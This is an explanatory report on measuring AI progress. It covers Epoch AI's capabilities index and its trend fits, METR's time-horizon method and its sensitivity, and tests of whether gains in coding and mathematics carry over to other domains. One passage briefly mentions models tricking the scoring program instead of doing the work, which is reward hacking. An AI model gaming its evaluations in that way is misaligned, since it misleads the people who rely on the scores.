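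The length of GPT-4's run as the top-scoring model shouldn't be given too much weight. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus ended that run with 126.5 points to GPT-4's 126.2, a small gap given GPT-4's 90% interval of 121 to 130. A successor, GPT-4 Turbo, had missed the record by 0.2 points five weeks before Claude 3 Opus.

The 90% interval for the break date ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. One explanation for the early date is that the first analysis required its two lines to meet. When scores jump, connected lines can reach the higher level only if the steeper one starts before the jump. The second analysis allows a gap, and its lines are almost five points apart in mid-September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

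### The latest values

The table shows some of the models that set records, as scored in the September data.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
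| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 was the last record-setting model included in the fit. The line for reasoning models, extended to 3 September, predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra came out at about that time and first scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put it at 169, level with Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166. The extended line predicted 167.2 for that week, so the pace of about 14 points a year held into the autumn.

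Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can move the scores of models whose own results haven't changed. GPT-6 Astra's score rose three points in seven weeks, but the model did not necessarily improve by that much. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 over the same period. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the data ending in December 2025 but trailed it by a quarter of a point in the September 2026 data. A trend should therefore use scores from a single fit.

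### Testing for acceleration

Straight lines are only one way to describe the trend. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers compared eight curves on four measures of ability. The measures were:

- ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- The logarithm of the 50% time horizon, which the evaluation group METR publishes.
- A mathematics index that applies item response theory to individual questions from FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and other tests.
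- A similar index for WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The WeirdML scores needed adjusting because a model can get some answers right by guessing and can't reach 100% on every question. If guessing yields 25% and the best possible result is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 50%.

In the list of curves, y is the score and t is the time in years. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data.

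| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Different for each type, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
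| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers used expanding-window validation. For ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores, then added one observation at a time and repeated this until the data ran out. They had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. To test whether a ranking was fragile, they also left out single observations or short blocks of data, and counted every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

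ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted from 2023. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a one-off jump and then a rate of progress two to three times as fast, predicted best across the three measures. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The data support a faster pace, but they aren't enough to determine whether the pace is still rising, which would make a large difference to a five-year extrapolation.

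The best-performing curve also relied on hindsight, since a forecaster in mid-2024 couldn't have drawn a line for reasoning models before any had been released. "Reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so the study can't isolate the cause.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change with confidence.

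Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which have many verifiable tasks. Progress in work that is harder to check, such as negotiating a contract, may not have sped up. The three measures also aren't independent evidence of acceleration, because a single improvement in verifiable tasks could have made all three rise faster.

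### Choices that move the result

Tracking only record-setting models measures the best available ability and ignores models that fell short. Using all releases would add small, cheap models, for which Epoch AI has patchier results, as it acknowledged in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress when each release counts once. The April study therefore repeated its tests with record-setters, with the main numbered releases of three companies, and with two kinds of daily series. Its broad conclusions held, so the choice of which models to include probably matters less than the other choices.

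The gap between 6 and 8 points a year suggests that the starting date matters more. Earlier data lengthen the trend, but Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023. The break date is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 17 months. The September analysis counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models is partly a comparison of two periods.

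The choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking. On ECI, GPT-6 Astra ranked first, four points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that on an index with different tests, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and came five points behind Fable 5.1. The two scales have different units, so only the order can be compared. Lee finds part of the explanation in ECI's scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics tests but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so an index with more software tests would have favoured Fable.

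Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks or publish only flattering results. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective publication. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, ECI understates how far those models trail closed ones.

Some critics doubt that a single scale can work. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It gives each model and each human group four abilities instead of one. One number is still a convenient summary for comparing models with each other, but it is much weaker evidence of how close they are to people. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that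 in November 2026 the two models at the top of ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

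## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

The ECI's unit is arbitrary, so a score of 169 means little outside the index. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

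### From stopwatch to curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a person a few seconds to projects that take about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Each must also be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems aren't a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

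Next, METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours, not the ordinary average of 4.7. A typical task has about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

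The model then attempts every task, usually six or eight times. METR runs it as an agent, after adjusting the agent's software on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Reviewers check any run in which the model may have tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The passes and failures provide the data for a curve. METR uses the same S-shaped function σ as the ECI, but the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty:

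p = σ(s × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope s is how much the log odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. METR fits h and s to the model's results. Some tasks belong to families of similar problems, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

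Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h ÷ 2^(ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ s)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
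|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes the same slope 0.87. His figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. The gap between the two horizons is wider than in the example because the model's curve was shallower.

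To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the results form the published interval.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

A model's 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though many readers think it means the model can work on its own for 12 hours. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete. An agent that runs for two days on a problem hasn't shown a two-day horizon, since a person might have solved the same problem in an afternoon.

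A model that succeeds half the time may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was near 50%, but the outcome depended more on the task than on luck. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A second attempt therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had independent even odds. In that case, two attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, but the chance rises only to 58% if a third of the tasks are certain successes, a third are impossible and a third have even odds.

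The person in the comparison is a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. An employee who already knows the code would often finish a two-hour task in less time.

A manager also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, points out in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In the example above, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about 11 minutes, but that figure is not very reliable. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

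### Seven months, then about four

For its original paper, published in March 2025, METR tested models going back to GPT-2 in 2019 on 170 tasks. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because later models improved faster.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the suite of 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling times under both versions, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

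| Models released | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over a year, a doubling time of 197 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, one of 131 days by 6.9, and one of 89 days by 17.

The figures in the first row agree closely partly because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the second row the doubling time fell by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. The new suite lowered the estimate for the first GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured speed of AI progress therefore depends partly on which tasks passed METR's quality checks.

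During 2026 the models began to outgrow the suite.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

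The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others are METR's January estimates. METR's March correction to its fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is so high because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Finding the point where success falls to 50% requires both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

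Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she found it implausible that ten more months of progress would leave models failing half of all 24-hour tasks.

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt such a task. Even in the January suite, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

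METR released another update in November 2026. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

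### How far the level can move

A horizon estimate such as 12 hours depends on many choices. Barry refitted the results for Opus 4.6 under several reasonable alternatives.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Use the same slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
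| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model gets extra successes, yet its 50% horizon falls. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no chance, so when the model fails a few of them, the whole curve has to be flatter to fit. This moves the 50% point up and the 80% point down. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours. The 80% horizon depends on the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement.

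Barry tested each method by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. Using one slope for all models gave the best predictions, which is a good reason to think that the published 12 hours was somewhat high.

The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of these five, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems like these.

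Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, he added artificial errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated backwards to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

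Some errors have the opposite effect. If a professional gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR ignores the attempt. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out, saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length.

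ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be as low as 5 hours or as high as 28. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an equal percentage error in all the human times moves the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress.

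### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026. They replaced log₂ t with a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data, and fitted one spline shared by all 26 models.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

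They then compared the methods on task families they had left out of the fit. The new curves scored better on average than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves are nearly identical for the strongest models, so the criticism hardly affects the headline figures for 2026.

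The reanalysis's spline model also gives each AI model an ability score, much like the ECI's capability value. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) better than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show ability accurately even where its time labels are wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Estimates of a model's horizon don't use its release date, so the fitting method doesn't assume the straight line on the chart. But they warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same line. If difficulty levels off again beyond that length, a modest gain in ability could produce a large jump in horizons. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. METR's November update moved into this range a month later.

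### What survives

Kwa concedes that he has no idea whether the "true" horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He stands by the long-run trend because the tasks in the suite differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error of two or three times matters little. The slope is almost the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

A rough calculation with only two models supports him. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months apart, and their horizons of 3.5 minutes and 12 hours differ by 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, which would make the doubling time 5.4 months, to 66 hours, which would make it 3.5 months. Pairing the top of GPT-4's interval with the bottom of Opus 4.6's gives the longest doubling time, which is still only 6.3 months, so horizons on tasks of this kind have clearly grown very fast.

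The evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker, because it depends on the long tasks, where METR has the fewest human times. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that a systematic error in estimating how long these tasks take people could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. If METR's estimates are too high, growth has been slower than it looks. ErnestScribbler suggests they may instead be too low, because METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, who work quickly. Growth would then have been understated, but only METR has the data to check this.

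More precise human times wouldn't make the suite more representative. Its tasks are all verifiable, the kind developers can train models on directly. METR also tends to choose tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could make growth look faster. Horizons in other fields are very different. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds similarly large gaps between METR-based estimates and horizons measured on work inside AI companies.

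As with the ECI, past data don't determine the shape of future growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to the results from the January suite. All four fit the existing data about equally well but diverged sharply when extended beyond it.

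## Testing whether success in one domain carries over to others

A model that completes 12-hour programming tasks may fail at one-hour tasks in another domain, but researchers tend to treat a good score as proof of a broad ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of a model that is credited with general mathematical reasoning because it does well on a mathematics benchmark.

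Success in one field can be weak evidence of ability in others. Developers may have built the system for that field alone, or focused its training on that kind of task because a famous benchmark used it. The field may also consist mainly of verifiable tasks, which are easy to train on.

### From AlphaGo to the mathematics of 2026

All of these reasons applied to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games and then had it play against itself. Because the rules of Go determine the winner, every game could be scored automatically and without error. The finished program could only play Go. In 2017 a successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go by a single general method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

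The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

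*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them, to gauge how unusual 2026 was. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it measures what models can do with mathematicians as well as alone.

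The figures don't support the deflationary explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a computer can look for one by trying many candidates, which takes speed more than understanding. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

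The results also did not come from systems specialized for mathematics in the way AlphaGo was specialized for Go. Claude models are general-purpose and also write software and answer letters. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model, and the company says that one agent with one prompt produced almost all of its results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, although the theorem about the zeta function probably cost far more.

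There is also some evidence of transfer within mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics.

Mathematics is about as checkable as a field can be. Complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, accompany 42% of OpenAI's results. The company posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of those, about 6% of the total. No person had solved these problems either, so the failures don't put the model below human level, but they do show how much a checker helps. A mathematician with Lean can discard thousands of failed formal proofs without reading them, whereas a lawyer who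 ordered 4,000 contracts and got 372 good ones would have to read them all to find them.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at any fixed task is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the skill then reflects the developer's effort. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In much simplified form:

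efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's measure of intelligence is a fraction. The numerator is large when the new situations differ a lot from anything the system has practised, and the denominator counts what the system started with and what it has seen since. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They score the same on a test of playing strength, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

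"On the Measure of Intelligence" gives a full version of its formula for intelligence using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute those lengths in general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't produce a score. It is also unclear how to treat a language model's pre-training. Every current model looks very inefficient if pre-training counts as experience, but a model that picks up a new format from three examples looks rather quick if pre-training counts as an inheritance, like the evolution of the human brain.

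A system that learns slowly could still do a great deal of work if it is cheap, fast and already familiar with most published knowledge, so an employer might not care how quickly it learns. That is reasonable for work with plenty of past examples to learn from, but less so for a job that changes every month.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the argument. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rules rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each task uses a different rule, so memorising old ones should help little.

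ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept its predecessor's format, but its tasks combine several rules or use rules that depend on context. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, and scores lower for using more actions than people need.

The human baselines differ between versions. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, online crowd workers averaged about 64%. On ARC-AGI-2 the average was about 60%, although each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts. On ARC-AGI-3 a score of 100% means finishing the games as efficiently as the human comparison players. The last row of the table comes from EconoTimes, and the rest comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

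| Version | Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Not reported |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 88% | About $4,500 (estimate) |
| 1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| 2 | March 2025 | Best models at launch | Under 5% | Not comparable |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | $15.72 |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% | $13.62 |
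| 3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% | Not comparable |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with an adapter | Not reported |

The cost of scoring about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of nearly 390 in a year. The starting cost is uncertain, since estimates for the o3 preview range from about $3,000 to $30,000 per task, but even the lowest estimate implies a drop by a factor of more than 250. This drop is relevant to Chollet's question because a model that tries thousands of candidate rules for each puzzle is closer to a search program than to a person who sees the rule.

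These scores also involved some targeting. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allow this because those tasks are meant for training, but it gave the model practice with the format, even though the particular puzzles in the test were new.

Since an adapter alone closed almost the whole gap on ARC-AGI-3, most of GPT-6 Astra's failures there probably weren't failures of learning.

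### Learning from experience

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a short game, whereas EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, tests learning over many games. Models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, repeatedly, and the benchmark measures whether they improve after studying their own mistakes. In that month's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart saw little evidence that they do.

The same newsletter reports on MirrorCode, in which models work for weeks without help to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. So models in mid-2026 could rebuild large programs but hardly improved at a board game by playing it. A human programmer who could rebuild such programs would almost certainly get better at the game by playing it.

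The result is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories in the ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. But one game is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and stronger models have come out since July. A model may also do poorly either because it fails to draw the right lesson from a defeat or because it writes the right lesson down and then doesn't use it. The second problem looks easier to fix with better software.

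### Work without an answer key

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. METR (2026) observed this distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

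For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it, so a design could apparently pass the bar without being good enough to use. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

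*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that over the same period, the length of the longest tasks models could complete in METR's main suite kept doubling about every 3.6 months, reaching about a working week. The comparison doesn't show that judgment is improving much more slowly. Faisal notes that there are few judgment tasks, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

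*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of philosophical judgment, which combines three benchmarks on philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI.

| Benchmark | What the model does | How it is graded | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts | Agreement with expert ratings | 60% |
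| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences | Logical consistency between answers | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Answer key | 20% |

According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree somewhat, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. METR's philosophy task in November was probably LMCA or something close to it, because METR (2026) had used LMCA to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

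Within the index, models did best where there was an answer key. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on DTBench, while the top scores on the other two benchmarks were well below the maximum. This may be because checkable answers make a skill easier to train, or because the multiple-choice questions were easier. Fable 5 also led many other benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index as a whole, so the ranking from checkable fields didn't carry over exactly.

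Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024. This doesn't mean progress is slower than on METR's exponential curve, because the ECI also rises in nearly straight lines while time horizons double, and those two scales express the same gains in different units. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to begin saturating around August 2027. A model could reach that point by learning Cooper's taste, since she rated nearly all of the arguments, though the other experts who rated some of them mostly agreed with her.

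### How to check for carry-over

An assessor should separate the tests that developers have trained for from those they haven't, then compare how fast scores rise in each group. Changes in log odds, the scale behind the ECI, measure this better than changes in percentage points. For example, an assessor could give the same three tests to two models that a laboratory released a year apart.

| Hypothetical test | Older model | Newer model | Gain in log odds | Share of coding gain |
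|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (targeted) | 40% | 80% | 1.79 | 100% |
| Negotiation (not targeted) | 10% | 20% | 0.81 | 45% |
| A new kind of puzzle | 20% | 30% | 0.54 | 30% |

In percentage points, the negotiation gain is a quarter of the coding gain, but in log odds it is nearly half. A ratio close to 100% would mean that progress is general, and one near zero would mean that the laboratory's spending on coding had improved little else. Tests also differ in discrimination (how sharply scores rise with ability), so an assessor needs several in each group before trusting the ratio. The nearest real example of an untargeted test is WeirdML, which showed no acceleration when progress in coding and mathematics sped up.

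The comparison has to use rates of progress, because levels can mislead. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons for software are 40 to 100 times longer than those for using a computer by sight, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both doubled every 131 days, computer use would stay only about two years behind software, but if computer-use horizons doubled half as often, the lag would grow every year.

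Next, the assessor needs kinds of task that no developer has seen. New questions in an old format aren't enough, because a model may have practised the format. *Alien Biology*, a proposal for testing agents, suggests generating problems instead of collecting them from human fields. The first score on a new kind of task is the most informative. Once the test is public, developers can train for it, so later scores depend on their interest in the test as well as the model's generality.

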